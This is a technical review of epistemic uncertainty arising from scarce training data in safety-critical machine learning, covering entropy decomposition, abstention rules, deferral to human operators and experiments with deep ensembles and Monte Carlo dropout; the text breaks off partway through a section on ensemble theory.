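# Epistemic uncertainty from scarce training data in safety-critical AI: detection, abstention and deferral to human operators

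## What a model cannot know from too few examples, and what it can do about it

Machine-learning models make predictions by generalising from examples, and these predictions tend to be good when the model has seen many examples of a situation. When examples are scarce, as with a rare disease, an odd road layout or a fault that has happened only twice, a prediction may be little better than a guess, but the user sees it in the same form as any other, often with a high confidence score. Researchers call the uncertainty that comes from such missing knowledge *epistemic*. In medicine, driving and other safety-critical work, engineers try to contain it by having the system detect when its training data were thin for the case at hand, withhold its output and leave the decision to a person, the *operator*.

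Safety-critical systems need detection, abstention and deferral because models often assign high probabilities to wrong answers. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, reproduce two photographs that a modern image classifier mislabelled, one as a typewriter keyboard with 83% certainty and the other as a stone wall with 88%. This overconfidence comes partly from how classifiers compute probabilities. They give each possible label a score, then convert the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax. With two labels, a gap of 2 between the scores becomes a probability of 88%, and a gap of 6 becomes 99.8%. In many common networks, the scores keep changing almost linearly beyond the training data, so the gap can keep growing as inputs get less like that data. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that the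 probabilities then approach certainty where the network had no data to learn from.

In May 2016 a driver died using an assisted-driving system whose perception software had confused the white side of a trailer with bright sky. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) suggests that the system might have made a better decision if it had been able to assign high uncertainty to that error. Someone or something would still have had to act on the warning.

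### Missing knowledge and plain chance

In a widely cited definition, Kendall and Gal describe epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". *Aleatoric* uncertainty remains however many examples one collects, because the same inputs can have different outcomes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili would give 50-50 odds on both. They can look up *kichwa* in a dictionary and learn that it means head, but no amount of reading will help them predict the coin toss.

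A model's epistemic uncertainty usually comes from a shortage of relevant examples. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) imagines a classifier trained on 100 photographs of dogs and one of a cat. It does passably on dogs but fails on many cats, and more cat photographs would fix this. The size of a dataset is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has enough relevant examples, since a million medical records can include only four patients like the one being assessed.

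"More data" can mean more rows (examples) or more columns (input features), and Heiss and colleagues separate the two. Suppose a model predicts from price and floor area whether a house will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, and more rows won't reduce that variation. Adding a column for location removes much of the apparent randomness, but it typically raises epistemic uncertainty because the model then has more to learn from the same number of sales. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that both kinds of uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic, depend on which inputs, outcomes and types of model one has fixed beforehand.

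*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the standard definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind. In its counterexample, the right prediction depends on a hidden fact with two possible values, which the ordinary stream of data never reveals. The uncertainty stays at exactly one bit however many examples that stream provides, yet a single observation from another source would remove it entirely. Similarly, more records from a hospital that admits only adults will not show how children react to a drug. The paper therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more samples of the same sort remove and a part that only a different source of data removes. This seems to improve on the standard definition for safety work, because an operator can gather data for years and still know nothing about the situations its machines have never been in.

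### Unfamiliar inputs are a separate problem

An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike those in the training data. Such inputs are easy to confuse with scarce data and with noise, and all three problems occur in hospitals. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists noisy inputs as one source of clinical error. Ultrasound scans, for example, vary with the skill of the person holding the probe and the patient's cooperation. The report separately lists shifts in the data, which cause models trained on images from particular MRI scanners to lose accuracy on images from other machines.

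An input can be far from the training data and still easy to predict. Heiss and colleagues give the example of an electronic component, with training data that cover temperatures from 10 to 120 °C and show every component above 100 °C failing. A reading of 500 °C is far out of distribution, but failure is still a safe prediction.

The dangerous mismatch is high confidence on an unfamiliar input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) considers a cat-or-dog classifier that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has some feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may assign a label with high confidence, although neither label can be right. The paper tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection. When the threshold was set so that 95% of familiar images were accepted as familiar, detectors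 that relied on the networks' output scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar images, on average. Conversely, familiar photographs that showed several objects produced high uncertainty merely because more than one label fitted. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) makes a similar point about road scenes, where a high uncertainty score may mark an ambiguous view of something familiar.

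Li and colleagues argue that even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not fix this. With unlimited examples of cats and dogs, a classifier's uncertainty about its own parameters shrinks to zero, but it can still encounter an airplane. The argument holds for epistemic uncertainty in this narrow sense, which is what most software computes. Another limit applies to every measure. Past tosses of a coin allow an estimate of its bias and of the error in that estimate, but, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, if someone may swap the coin between tosses, even the estimate of one's own uncertainty becomes unreliable.

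### Two predictions of 50%

A single confidence score doesn't show how much data supports it. Suppose a hospital wants to predict a surgical complication from its records, and the complication occurred in 2 of 4 patients of one kind and in 200 of 400 patients of another. A model that uses these observed rates would predict a 50% chance of the complication for the next patient of either kind, even though the estimate based on four patients is much less certain.

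A uniform prior on $\theta$, the unknown true rate of complications in a group, treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible before anyone opens the records. After $k$ complications in $n$ patients, $\theta$ has a Beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$, and the predicted probability of a complication in the next patient is its mean, $(k+1)/(n+2)$. This is 3/6 for the small group and 201/402 for the large one, which are both exactly 50%.

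The spread around them, however, shrinks as the number of patients grows. When half of $n$ patients had the complication, the standard deviation of the plausible rates is $1/(2\sqrt{n+3})$, or about 0.19 for four patients and 0.025 for 400. The true rate has a 95% probability of lying between 15% and 85% in the small group, and between 45% and 55% in the large one.

Entropy puts the same difference in a form that also works for neural networks. The entropy of a yes-or-no prediction with probability $p$ is $H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. It is 0 bits for a certainty and 1 bit, the maximum, for an even chance. The total splits into two parts:

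$$\underbrace{H\big(\mathbb{E}[p(y\mid\theta)]\big)}_{\text{total entropy}} \;=\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(p(y\mid\theta))\big]}_{\text{expected entropy (aleatoric)}} \;+\; \underbrace{I(y;\theta)}_{\text{mutual information (epistemic)}}$$

The expected entropy is the uncertainty that would remain for a forecaster who knew the true rate, averaged over the plausible rates. The rest of the total entropy is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing the true rate would help in predicting the next patient's outcome. It also equals how much that outcome is expected to reveal about the rate.

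For the group of four, the averaging gives $(1/4+1/5+1/6)/\ln 2 \approx 0.89$ bits, so the epistemic part is about 0.11 bits. For the group of 400, it gives $(1/202+1/203+\dots+1/402)/\ln 2\approx 0.998$ bits, so the epistemic part is about 0.002 bits. A hospital with no records would also predict 50%.

| Complications in the records | Prediction | Standard deviation | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
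|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patients yet | 50% | 0.289 | 1 | 0.721 | 0.279 |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.189 | 1 | 0.890 | 0.110 |
| 200 of 400 | 50% | 0.025 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

If the next patient in the small group has the complication, the prediction rises from 50% to 57%. In the large group, it rises only to 50.1%. A screen that displays "50%" for both groups omits this difference, and no later processing can recover it from that number alone.

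Nobody can list every plausible setting of a neural network's parameters, so engineers use a sample. A common choice is a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained separately on the same task. Their disagreement is used to estimate the spread of plausible rates. Heiss and colleagues compare the two situations to consulting several doctors, who may all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, or may give confident diagnoses that contradict each other. The average of their replies looks similar in both cases.

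The absolute size of the mutual information needs careful interpretation. Total ignorance scores only 0.28 bits in the table, while an ensemble split evenly between a confident yes and a confident no would score a full bit. Some researchers object to that ordering because they think complete ignorance should rank highest. Heiss and colleagues take the pragmatic view that both should be labelled "very high" and that it matters little which is higher.

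### When to withhold an answer

*Abstention* means withholding an output on a particular case. The classic account of when to do it is Chow's rule, from work that Chow published in 1957 and 1970. Let a wrong answer cost 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention some fixed amount $c$. If the most probable label has probability $p_{\max}$, then answering costs $1-p_{\max}$ on average. So abstain when the chance of error exceeds the cost of abstaining:

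$$1-p_{\max} > c.$$

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) applies this to two labels with $c=0.2$. The model answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and abstains in between. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets $c$, the penalty for abstaining, vary from case to case, which suits a hospital ward where withholding an answer does little harm at noon but a lot at three in the morning.

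The rule abstains on both groups of patients, since an even chance of error exceeds 20%, but the reasons differ. This difference matters because abstaining postpones the decision, and what to do next depends on the source of the uncertainty. Records from other hospitals could greatly change the prediction for the group of four, but they would add almost nothing for the group of 400, where only a new measurement on each patient could help. The source would be irrelevant if one had to decide now, a point that Hüllermeier and Waegeman report Bayesians often make.

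A worse problem is that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are known exactly, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out is never the case in practice. Suppose the complication had occurred in 0 of 4 patients. A model that simply matched frequencies would put the risk at 0% and answer "no complication" with certainty. The uniform prior gives 1/6, or 17%, which is under the 20% limit, so the system would also answer. Yet by the same calculation there is about one chance in three that the true rate is above 20%. A prior that mildly favours middling rates, a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2, gives 25%, so the system would abstain. The decision therefore depends on the choice of prior when there are only four patients, but not when the complication has occurred in 0 of 400, because both priors then give 0.5% or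 less.

An abstaining system needs two numbers to describe it. *Coverage* is the share of cases on which it gives an output, and *selective risk* is the error rate on those cases. In the notation of *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026), a gate $g(x)$ equals 1 when the system answers case $x$ and 0 when it abstains, so that

$$\text{coverage}=P(g(x)=1),\qquad \text{selective risk}=P(\text{error}\mid g(x)=1).$$

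Either number alone misleads. A system can reach a tiny selective risk by answering almost nothing.

The *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate among the predictions a system keeps (risk) against the fraction it keeps (coverage). *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) shows how to draw one for cervical screening by ranking the test predictions by confidence, keeping only the most confident fraction, recording the error rate among those kept, and repeating this for every fraction up to the whole set. Suppose ten predictions are ranked from most to least confident, and the seventh, ninth and tenth are wrong. The risk is 30% at full coverage, 12.5% (one error in eight) at 80% coverage, and zero at 60% coverage. A confident mistake about a rarely seen kind of case would put an error at the top of the ranking, where no threshold could remove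 it without making the system abstain on every case.

*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the formal study of this trade-off to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep networks in 2017, using the largest softmax probability as the confidence score. That score remains the usual baseline, although it is known to perform poorly on ambiguous or unrecognisable inputs.

Correcting a model's confidence scores can improve its *calibration*, which is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right. If a model is well calibrated, nine in ten of the predictions it makes at 90% confidence are correct. Calibration is worth having, but it is an average, so it can hide poor performance on rare cases. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 950 concern common cases and are right 92% of the time, while 50 concern a rare kind and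 are right 52% of the time. That makes 874 plus 26 correct answers, or 900. The model is perfectly calibrated at this level of confidence, even though it is wrong on almost half of the rare cases. The usual corrections also stretch or squeeze the scores without changing their order, so they cannot repair a bad ranking (Rabanser, 2025, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*).

### When a person takes over

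*Deferral* is abstention in which the system passes the case to a person or another decision-maker. It is easy to miscalculate whether this helps.

Suppose a model errs on 10% of cases, which is 100 errors in 1,000. It defers the fifth of cases that look most uncertain, and on those 200 it would have erred 30% of the time, or 60 times. The other 800 cases contain the remaining 40 errors, so its selective risk is 5%. It is tempting to report that deferral has halved the error rate. But somebody still has to decide the 200 deferred cases. If the operator errs on 20% of them, that adds 40 errors, and the team errs on 80 cases in 1,000, or 8%. If the operator errs on 30%, the total is back to 100 and the gain is gone. At 40% the team does worse than the model would have done alone. In general,

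$$\text{team error} = \text{coverage}\times\text{selective risk} + (1-\text{coverage})\times\text{operator's error on deferred cases}.$$

The benefit of deferral depends on the operator's error rate *on the deferred cases*, which may be high even if the operator's overall record is good. An experienced clinician may well do better than the model when it defers because it has seen few examples, but when the outcome is close to a coin toss, a clinician with the same information will do no better and deferral only adds work. Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty therefore helps to decide which cases are worth an operator's time. A poor choice of cases can even do harm. If the system had picked its 200 cases at random and the operator had still erred on 20% of them, the team would have made 120 errors.

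The operator's error rate also depends on what the machine displays. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. If the system shows its provisional answer with each deferred case and the operator simply accepts it, the operator's error rate on those cases is the model's own 30%. The deferral has then achieved nothing, although the log will record 200 human decisions. The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Blanket distrust also fails, because it discards the machine's correct answers. Designers also can't assume that the operator will stay attentive. The National Academies, discussing robots in manufacturing, cite studies in which human monitoring broke down as the tasks grew more complex and each person had more robots to supervise.

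Any arrangement of this kind depends on three parts. The *signal* is a number or label meant to show that an output may be unreliable, and it has to do so when relevant training data were scarce. The *trigger* turns the signal into an abstention or a deferral. It may be a fixed threshold, a test from conformal prediction (a statistical method that compares a new case with past cases and measures how unusual it is), or a rule learned from records of when people do better than the model. The *person's response* is what the operator then does with the case, given the time, information and habits they actually have.

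## Image classifiers trained on deliberately small datasets

An uncertainty signal that responds to missing data should rise when researchers remove training data. They can test this by training the same kind of model on smaller and smaller subsets of a dataset and measuring the signal on the same test cases each time. Most of these experiments use images because image datasets are large and easy to cut down. With tens of thousands of training images, the signal mostly rises as expected when data is removed. With a few hundred, which is closer to what a hospital might have for a rare disease, some experiments found that the signal fell instead.

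### How deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout produce a signal

To build a deep ensemble, engineers train one network design several times on the same data. Each copy starts from different random weights and goes through the training examples in a different random order. Training adjusts the weights to predict the right labels on those examples, but many settings of the weights can do this, and the copies end up with different ones. The copies should give similar answers on images much like the training set, but the data doesn't force them to agree on other images. To classify a new image, the system averages the probabilities that the copies give for each label.

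Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. During training, dropout sets a random share of the network's internal units to zero at every step, so that it can't depend on any one of them. Engineers normally switch dropout off after training, but in Monte Carlo dropout they leave it on and run the same image through the network perhaps 30 or 50 times. Each run switches off different units and gives a slightly different prediction, so the runs can stand in for the members of an ensemble. Training takes less time than it would for an ensemble, but prediction is slow. Kendall and Gal found that 50 runs often made their network 50 times slower, which matters in a car because it has to react quickly.

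Suppose three ensemble members estimate the probability that a photograph shows a cat rather than a dog at 90%, 80% and 10%. The average is 60%, and the entropy of a 60% prediction is 0.97 bits. The members' own entropies are 0.47, 0.72 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.55. The difference of 0.42 bits is the mutual information, which measures the epistemic part of the uncertainty.

| Members' probabilities of "cat" | Average | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
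|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 10% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 99%, 99%, 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

If three ensemble members each assign 99% probability to "cat", the measured epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are both close to zero, even if the animal is not a cat. This can happen when all three learned the same misleading pattern from a handful of photographs. The method therefore works only if scarce data make networks disagree. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* disputes that link with theorems about how ensembles train.

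### Shrinking the whole training set

In 2017 Kendall and Gal trained networks with Monte Carlo dropout on a quarter, a half and all of two small datasets. The first had 400 training images, and the task was to estimate the distance to each point in a photograph. The average epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78 as the data grew, while the aleatoric variance stayed near 0.5. The second had 367 training images, and the task was to label every pixel of a road scene as road, car, pavement and so on. There the epistemic variance fell from 0.00196 to 0.00166 to 0.00136. Both results agree with the theory that more data reduces epistemic uncertainty, but the amount of data varied only fourfold and neither task was to classify whole images.

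The networks were also tested on indoor photographs, which were unlike anything in their training data. The road-scene network's uncertainty signal jumped to 10.9 when it had trained on a quarter of the data and 11.8 when it had trained on all of it. This seems right, since training on more street scenes doesn't teach a network about indoor ones. The distance network's signal on indoor photographs, however, fell from 15.0 to 4.87 with more outdoor training data. That is lower than the 7.73 that the quarter-trained version gave on familiar scenes, so an alarm threshold tuned on one version of the distance network would be wrong for the other.

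Later work found the same downward trend in many more networks. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, trained classifiers on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes with 50,000 for training. For ensembles and for Monte Carlo dropout, epistemic uncertainty roughly followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same proportion. But it rose with more data when they combined dropout with a training method that favours "flat" solutions, where small changes to the weights do little harm. It stayed level when they fine-tuned a language model that had already trained on a huge amount of text. A quarter of CIFAR10 is still 12,500 images, so these results are weak evidence of how epistemic uncertainty behaves when data is truly scarce.

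*Exploring the Limits of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Low-Shot Settings* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) compared seven methods, including an ordinary network as the baseline, on CIFAR10 and Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. It trained them on nine dataset sizes, from one to 5,000 images per class, with five trials at each size. All the methods became more confident as the data grew, but most were badly calibrated on test images when the training set was small. At these small sizes, the uncertainty methods were also at their worst at distinguishing test images from images in a different collection. Uncertainty can therefore rise when data are scarce and still be a poor guide to which outputs to withhold. The study measured total entropy and the highest label probability, so it does not show how much of the change in confidence was due to epistemic uncertainty.

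Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, measured epistemic uncertainty separately, using mutual information. They trained an ensemble of ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR10 subsets of different sizes. From about a thousand images upwards, mutual information on the test images fell as the training set grew. Below a thousand, it rose as they added images, so it gave less warning when training data was scarcer. With large training sets, misclassified images had clearly higher uncertainty than correctly classified ones. With the smallest sets, the two groups had about the same scores, so the scores could not help anyone decide which outputs to distrust.

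They then repeated the test with simpler networks of many sizes, using both ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, more data lowered the signal for any given network. On CIFAR10, the signal was among its lowest in a region where large networks had trained on few images, which is where theory predicts the highest values. Fellaji and Pennerath call this region the "hole". To check its practical effect, they tested the CIFAR10 networks on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had never seen. In the hole, a randomly chosen house number scored higher than a familiar image less than half the time, which is worse than chance. The large networks still classified more accurately than small ones trained on the same images, so accuracy did not reveal the problem.

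de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reached a more favourable result at similar sizes. They retrained models on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of four datasets, with five repetitions. One percent of CIFAR10 is 500 images, well inside the range where Fellaji and Pennerath saw the reversal. Yet the epistemic part of the entropy generally fell as data were added, and in ensembles of ten it followed the error rate with a correlation above 0.95.

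The aleatoric estimate should have stayed level as the amount of data grew, but it usually rose. The individual networks trained on 500 images were overconfident, so the system underestimated aleatoric uncertainty when data were scarce. Because the aleatoric and epistemic estimates moved in opposite directions, an operator who saw only their sum might notice little change.

Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general dataset, changed this pattern. When de Jong and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a pretrained ResNet18 on CIFAR10, all from the same starting weights, the epistemic estimates were very small and the two kinds of uncertainty rose and fell almost together. This is a problem for safety work because pretraining is a common remedy for scarce data. But uncertainty estimates can still reflect the size of the training set after pretraining. In *Bayesian uncertainty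 estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained network ten times on chest X-rays, with training sets from about 138 to 137,593 images. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the network's outputs over 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout. Larger training sets gave lower uncertainty at every stage of training, and this ordering held for each of the eight findings the network was trained to detect.

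### Failure recordings from one region of a robot's task

All these experiments reduce the training data uniformly. The usual problem in a deployed system is that it has plenty of data overall but very little about one situation. Shithil and Liu (October 2026) come closer to this problem in *SEVI*, which describes a robot arm that learns by trial and error to plug a USB connector into a slot on a motherboard. A second network, the safety critic, checks each proposed movement. If either the predicted risk of a violation or the critic's epistemic uncertainty is too high, a separately trained recovery policy steers the arm to a safer position.

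The critic is *evidential*, which means that it estimates its own uncertainty in one pass, with no ensemble and no repeated runs. For each movement it outputs four numbers. One of them, $m$, gives the predicted risk, and the other three give the epistemic variance:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

Here $\nu$ works somewhat like a count of supporting examples, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the noise. Doubling $\nu$ with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fixed halves the epistemic variance. The critic learns all three from its training data, so $\nu$ may not match the real number of relevant examples.

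Shithil and Liu took 200 recordings from one fixed region where USB insertions fail. They trained the critic on 20, 100 and 200 of them, three times each, and tested every version on the same 50 held-out recordings. The critic's uncertainty fell consistently as the number of training recordings grew. Each recording can contain up to 120 time steps, so even the smallest training set may have given the critic as many as 2,400 closely related examples. The test covered only the evidential critic, so it doesn't show whether an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout would have responded the same way to the same recordings.

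In three-hour training sessions on the real robot arm, unsafe events averaged 32 when recovery depended on predicted risk alone and 15 when it also depended on uncertainty. The final success rate rose from 66% to 83%. No person took part in the recovery decisions. The benefit depended on an effective recovery policy, which Shithil and Liu had trained on 200 human demonstrations.

### Why the results differ

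| Study | Model | Training data | Epistemic signal as data grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Gal | Monte Carlo dropout | 25% to 100% of about 400 images | Fell |
| Rosso and colleagues | Ensembles; Monte Carlo dropout | 25% to 100% of CIFAR10 | Usually fell |
| Fellaji and Pennerath | Ten ResNet18s | Small to large subsets of CIFAR10 | Rose up to about 1,000 images, then fell |
| de Jong and colleagues | Ensembles of ten, trained from scratch | 1% to 100%, with longer training on small sets | Fell |
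| Hauke and colleagues | Pretrained network, Monte Carlo dropout | 138 to 137,593 X-rays | Fell |
| Shithil and Liu | Evidential critic | 20 to 200 recordings of one region | Fell |

Training time is one plausible reason for the disagreement. Researchers usually measure it in epochs, or passes through the whole training set, and a smaller set gives fewer weight updates per pass. In Valdenegro-Toro's experiment, with 64 images per update and 100 epochs, a network with ten training images got 100 updates and a network with 50,000 got about 78,000. All the networks in that experiment still converged, but a network that has had too few updates gives similar probabilities to every label. Ten such networks agree with one another, so their mutual information is close to zero even though none has learned anything useful.

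de Jong and colleagues avoided this by increasing the number of epochs as they cut the data, so that a model trained on 1% went through its examples a hundred times as often. They showed on a toy problem that their model underfits otherwise. Fellaji and Pennerath used a fixed 100 or 200 epochs for their simpler networks. That may explain part of the hole, but probably not all of it, since the hole was deepest for large networks and these were more accurate than the small ones. An engineer can at least check for undertrained networks, because their *total* entropy will be high. A system that abstains on total entropy would still withhold those answers.

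Training for too long also raises the signal. Hauke and colleagues measured it every five epochs and found that it fell for the first 20 to 30 epochs, then rose as the network began to overfit, improving on its training images while getting worse on new ones. The rise is a useful warning of overfitting, but it also means that two models trained on the same data can have different signals because one trained for longer.

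A larger network can fit the same few examples in more ways, so its copies ought to disagree more. In *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) tested this on CIFAR10 by comparing each network with the next smaller one. With ordinary ensembles, the smaller network had the lower epistemic uncertainty, as expected, in only 15% of comparisons. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in a more modern design. The epistemic share of total uncertainty shrank to about 20% as the network grew from 4 million to 41 million parameters.

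One proposed explanation is that a large network already behaves like an ensemble. If each large network averages over many internal parts, random differences between those parts largely cancel out, so separate copies of the network will nearly agree for a reason unrelated to how much data they saw. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) demonstrates this effect with random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. The more trees each forest contains, the less the forests disagree. Whether this is the main cause in neural networks remains an open question.

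Christensen and colleagues add an arithmetical cause. Suppose nine of ten ensemble members assign a label a probability of 100% and the tenth assigns it 99%. The aleatoric part is then 0.008 bits and the epistemic part only 0.003. When a limited number of members are nearly certain and nearly agree, the formula always makes the epistemic part smaller than the aleatoric part. Larger networks tend to be more certain. Adding members eases the problem but takes more computing.

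A smaller signal can still be useful. In the same experiments, larger networks were better at separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones, because that task depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. A fixed alarm threshold does depend on their size, so one chosen for a small network may almost never be reached after an upgrade to a larger one. The error rate on common cases will not reveal the problem.

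Which classes lose data probably matters too, but none of these studies isolated that effect. de Jong and colleagues took the same share from every class, so a network trained on 1% of CIFAR10 has few examples of any class and learns both general features and categories poorly. An ensemble trained on five photographs of cats and 45,000 of other things would learn good general features, but its members might confidently agree that a cat is a dog. Kendall and Gal saw larger epistemic uncertainty around people in an image from a dataset where people were rare, which is somewhat encouraging, but they observed this in one image and did not run a controlled test. The SEVI result is the closest to a controlled test, but it comes from a different method on a different kind of task.

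### Making the members disagree

Fellaji and colleagues proposed a repair that they call *conflictual loss*. In an ensemble for ten classes, they assign each of ten networks a favourite class and train it with a small bias towards that class. The network assigned to class $c$ minimises

$$L_c(\theta)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\Big[\log p(y\mid x,\theta)+\lambda\log p(c\mid x,\theta)\Big],$$

where the first term rewards the correct label $y$ and the second rewards the favourite. They set $\lambda=0.05$, which amounts to one fake example of the favourite class for every twenty real ones. Where the real examples say little, each network leans towards its own favourite and the ensemble disagrees. Where they are plentiful and clear, the bias has little effect, although it never quite disappears. For a training image with one unambiguous label, the loss is lowest when the network gives about 95% to that label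 and 5% to its favourite.

Simple networks were trained on between 0.5% and 100% of the available data, starting at about 200 images for CIFAR10. On CIFAR10, the uncertainty signal fell in 42% of steps to the next larger training set for ordinary ensembles, and in 98% for conflictual ensembles. Conflictual ensembles also fixed the problem with network size almost completely, which surprised their inventors. Accuracy stayed about the same.

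Conflictual loss improved detection much less, and only for unfamiliar images. Averaged over all network and training-set sizes on CIFAR10, the chance that the signal ranked an unfamiliar image above a familiar one rose from 69% to 74%. The chance that it ranked a misclassified image above a correct one went from 75% to 74%, and on house numbers it fell from 83% to 78%. Conflictual loss therefore makes the average signal respond to scarce data as theory requires, but does not make it better at identifying the mistakes that a person should see. Fellaji and colleagues tested it only on small, simple networks and leave open whether it works for larger ones.

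JUCAL, from Heiss and colleagues, works on an ensemble after training. It has two adjustable constants. Let $f_m$ be the scores that member $m$ gives the labels before softmax, and $\bar f$ the average over members. JUCAL replaces them with

$$f_m'=\frac{\bar f+c_2\,(f_m-\bar f)}{c_1}.$$

A $c_1$ above 1 makes every member less confident, and a $c_2$ above 1 moves the members' predictions further apart. The method tries many pairs of values on a set of labelled cases and keeps the pair that gives the true labels the highest probability overall. Ordinary calibration has a single constant, so it can't lower one kind of uncertainty while raising the other.

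For example, take two labels and three members whose scores favour the first label by 1, 2 and 3. Their average probability for it is 85%. Setting $c_2=2$ and leaving $c_1$ at 1 changes the gaps to 0, 2 and 4, which lowers the average to 79%. If all three gaps had been 2, changing $c_2$ would have had no effect. JUCAL can amplify only existing disagreement, so it can't remove the hole that Fellaji and Pennerath found if the members there agree almost exactly.

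Heiss and colleagues compared ensembles trained on 10% of the data with ensembles trained on all of it, using six text-classification datasets. After calibration with JUCAL, 50-member ensembles had lower epistemic uncertainty with the full data on all six datasets, and five-member ensembles did on five. Aleatoric uncertainty showed no consistent trend, which is desirable. JUCAL also improved the ranking of uncertain cases, which calibration with a single constant left unchanged.

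None of this tests JUCAL under severe scarcity, where it may work poorly because it applies the same two constants to every input and needs labelled cases to choose them. If the labelled cases include thousands of common ones and four rare ones, the constants will depend almost entirely on the common ones. Heiss and colleagues list their use of rather large calibration sets as a limitation.

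## The dispute over whether disagreement between models measures missing data

Engineers who use a deep ensemble as a warning device assume that its members disagree where training data were scarce. The experiments with shrinking datasets mostly support this assumption for images, but they do not explain why it should hold. Theorists argued over that question in 2025 and 2026. One proved that disagreement can vanish while knowledge is still missing, and others objected that disagreement leaves out errors all the members share. Defenders replied that ensembles capture the largest part of epistemic uncertainty.

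### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

Robin Young, in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, contradicts the usual definition. Young's example uses coin flips, but the hospital that admits only adults can have the same structure.

Suppose a drug works by one of two equally likely mechanisms. Half of adults improve whichever mechanism is at work, but 10% of children improve under one and 90% under the other. A hospital should forecast a 50% chance of improvement for the first child it treats, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the mechanism would still leave 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits are epistemic. Adult records cannot reduce this epistemic uncertainty, but observing the outcome for a single child would cut it to 0.21 bits.

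Under the standard definition, epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data removes, so those 0.53 bits must be aleatoric. The mutual-information measure, however, counts all of them as epistemic. Young uses this kind of case to prove that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

A natural defence is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data or other. Young grants that most practitioners would say this if asked, but argues that their tools are built on the stricter definition. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the same source, and researchers validate uncertainty signals by checking that they fall as the dataset grows. The shrinking-dataset experiments were checks of this sort, and a signal can pass them yet give no warning about kinds of patients the hospital has never admitted.

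The hospital in the example is an extreme case because it has treated no children. If one patient in 1,000 is a child, ordinary records eventually remove the uncertainty, but slowly. Young's bound implies that, on average, at least a quarter of it remains through the first 780 records.

More data can create epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a patient's outcome and a gene are two independent coin tosses. Knowing the gene would not help to predict the outcome, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. If a test then reveals only whether the two match, knowing the gene would settle the outcome, so the epistemic uncertainty rises to one bit. A signal can therefore rise as data arrive without being faulty. The "hole" that Fellaji and Pennerath found is probably still a fault, because their added images came from the same classes as the test images, and the signal also failed to pick out errors.

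### Two theorems about what ensembles measure

Young's collapse theorem applies to networks that learn from many example datasets how to predict from a new one. It assumes that the network can represent the best possible forecast, that this forecast alone minimises the average loss, and that enough training brings the network arbitrarily close to it from any random start. The disagreement measure must also be bounded, vary continuously and equal zero when all members of the ensemble agree. Under these assumptions, every member approaches the same forecast, so their disagreement approaches zero. But longer training does not change how much knowledge is missing, because that is a property of the problem.

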